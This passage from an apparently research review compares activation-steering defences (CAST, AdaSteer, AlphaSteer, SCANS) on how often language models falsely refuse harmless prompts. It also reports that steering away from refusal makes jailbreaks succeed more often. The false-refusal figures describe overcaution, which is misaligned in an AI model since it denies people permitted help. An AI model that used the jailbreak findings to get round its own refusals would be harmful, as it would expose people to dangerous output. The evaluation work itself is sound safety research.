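|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Steering every prompt | 45.7 | 40.4 | 62.1 | 41.2 |
| CAST | 63.1 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 64.0 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 54.4 |
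| AlphaSteer | 61.6 | 51.7 | 65.8 | 48.2 |

With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, or about one question in 1,400, but its refusal rate on harmless variants rose by 26 points. Gemma's accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and its refusal rate on harmless variants rose by 22 points.

CAST steers the model only when a prompt opens its gate. An exam question about chemistry or law usually looks nothing like a jailbreak, so the gate stays closed and the model answers exactly as it would without steering. A harmless question worded or laid out like a harmful request can open the gate, and CAST then steers the model at full strength. A nearly unchanged MMLU score therefore shows mainly that exam questions don't open the gate.

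In Mistral 7B, by contrast, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer raised the refusal rate on harmless variants by only about three points but lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 and 10 points. Both methods adjust steering strength continuously and were fitted using harmless examples from everyday instructions and a set of prompts used to test refusals. The MMLU questions, each preceded by five solved examples, resemble neither source, which may be why the methods steered the model more strongly on them than on the harmless variants.

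The causes of false refusals also varied by method and model. In Llama, AlphaSteer's false refusals came mostly from prompts that kept the structure of a harmful request after the harmful content was removed. CAST's came more from structure in Llama and more from alarming words in Gemma. XSTest relies on alarming words, so it could miss false refusals caused by structure. More harmless training examples might help, but they would need to contain the feature that triggers the refusals.

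### Why estimates for CAST disagree

Published estimates of CAST's cost range from almost nothing to over 60 points:

| Source | Models | Harmless prompts | Rise in harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen 1.5, OLMo, Hermes 2 Pro | Everyday instructions | 1 to 2 points |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 | Everyday instructions | 56 to 66 points, average 62 |
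| Canesse and colleagues | Five models, 3 to 109 billion parameters | Variants of harmful requests | 4 to 26 points |

The two teams with the most extreme estimates both used instructions from the Alpaca collection, so harder prompts can't explain the gap.

The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the gap either. Chhabra and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count refusals, and another judge would give a somewhat different total. But even a judge that missed nearly half of all refusals, as the phrase list in an earlier comparison did, would reduce 62 points to about 35, not two.

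The remaining explanations are the models and the tuning. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, steering every prompt raised false refusals by 94 points on average. If CAST used the same vector and strength, its gate must have opened for about two thirds (62/94) of everyday instructions, and so failed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold may have been wrong for these models, since fine-tuning can shift activations and CAST's thresholds can be very small. Lee and colleagues searched by hand for the steering layers and strength and automatically for the gate's settings, so their results are for CAST after considerable tuning.

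Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, provide the best evidence that the gate itself is unreliable. They tested CAST on six Llama and Gemma models with the same data and judges throughout. Unsteered, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmless prompts. With a gate for crime, the results included:

| Model | Harmful refused, every prompt steered | Harmless refused, every prompt steered | Harmful refused, CAST | Harmless refused, CAST |
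|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 25.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.2% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.4% | 48.6% | 65.4% | 48.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.2% | 49.6% | 79.4% | 19.0% |

The gate worked very well in Llama 3.1 8B. In the 3B model it missed many harmful requests, and in the 1B model it made no difference, presumably because it opened for nearly every prompt. With a gate for hate speech, however, the 1B model refused 71% of harmful prompts and only 1% of harmless ones. The side effects of CAST therefore depend on both the model and the condition.

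Kasliwal and colleagues compared CAST with their own method, which edits the weights, and the tuning favored theirs. They limited false refusals when choosing their method's strength, but tuned the other methods to reach a comparable refusal rate on harmful prompts and then only recorded the false refusals.

A defense that doesn't increase over-refusal may also fail to stop jailbreaks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that CAST left Falcon-Mamba 7B's over-refusal at its usual 12%, but all three kinds of jailbreak had a measured success rate of 100%. Many of the replies counted as successes were probably incoherent.

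CAST is the name of more than one method. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), it means steering whenever a prompt's cosine similarity to a harmless reference falls below 0.3, a fixed value chosen without a threshold search. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) use the name for an unrelated method that removes side effects from steering vectors.

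*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* also uses only 50 harmless prompts, and counts how often the defense switches on instead of how often the model refuses. Fifty prompts are too few to detect the rates that matter in practice. A model that refuses 6% of harmless requests would have about a 1 in 22 chance of refusing none of the 50. In the traffic example, that model would turn away 5,970 harmless requests.

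### Steering away from refusal

Steering away from refusal can reduce over-refusal. *SCANS*, an early method from Cao, Yang and Zhao, computes a refusal vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, then adds it when a prompt seems harmful and subtracts it when one seems harmless.

The software appends an agreeable word such as "Sure" to the prompt and measures how the activation changes. If the change resembles the average change for harmful prompts, the software steers the model towards refusal. Otherwise, it steers the model away from refusal. The agreeable word helps because a model likely to refuse a harmless prompt may initially represent it much like a harmful one.

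In Llama 2 7B Chat, this steering method cut refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58% to 9%, while refusals of unsafe prompts fell only from 100% to 93.5%. Across four models from 2023, refusals of safe prompts fell by an average of 25 percentage points. Those models refused unusually many harmless requests, so newer ones may have less to gain. The harmful prompts in these tests were also mostly plain requests, which are easier to recognise than jailbreaks.

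Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested jailbreaks as well. They compared five ways of steering away from false refusals in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also included harmful requests paired with refusals when computing the vectors, to help preserve the refusals that the models should keep. The table gives their results for difference-in-means:

| Model | Harmless but alarming prompts answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
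|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The models answered more harmless prompts and stayed fairly safe on plain harmful requests. MMLU scores mostly changed little. But resistance to jailbreaks fell in every model, and also with the other four methods.

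Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason. In a plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did. Steering that helps the model answer harmless requests can therefore also help it answer jailbroken harmful ones. The same risk arises with AdaSteer when its steering strength becomes negative.

Steering for unrelated purposes can also weaken refusals. Li and Kasneci found that steering with vectors for traits such as self-awareness raised average attack success rates by 10 to 18 points in three models. Removing one learned component from each vector reversed nearly all of the increase.
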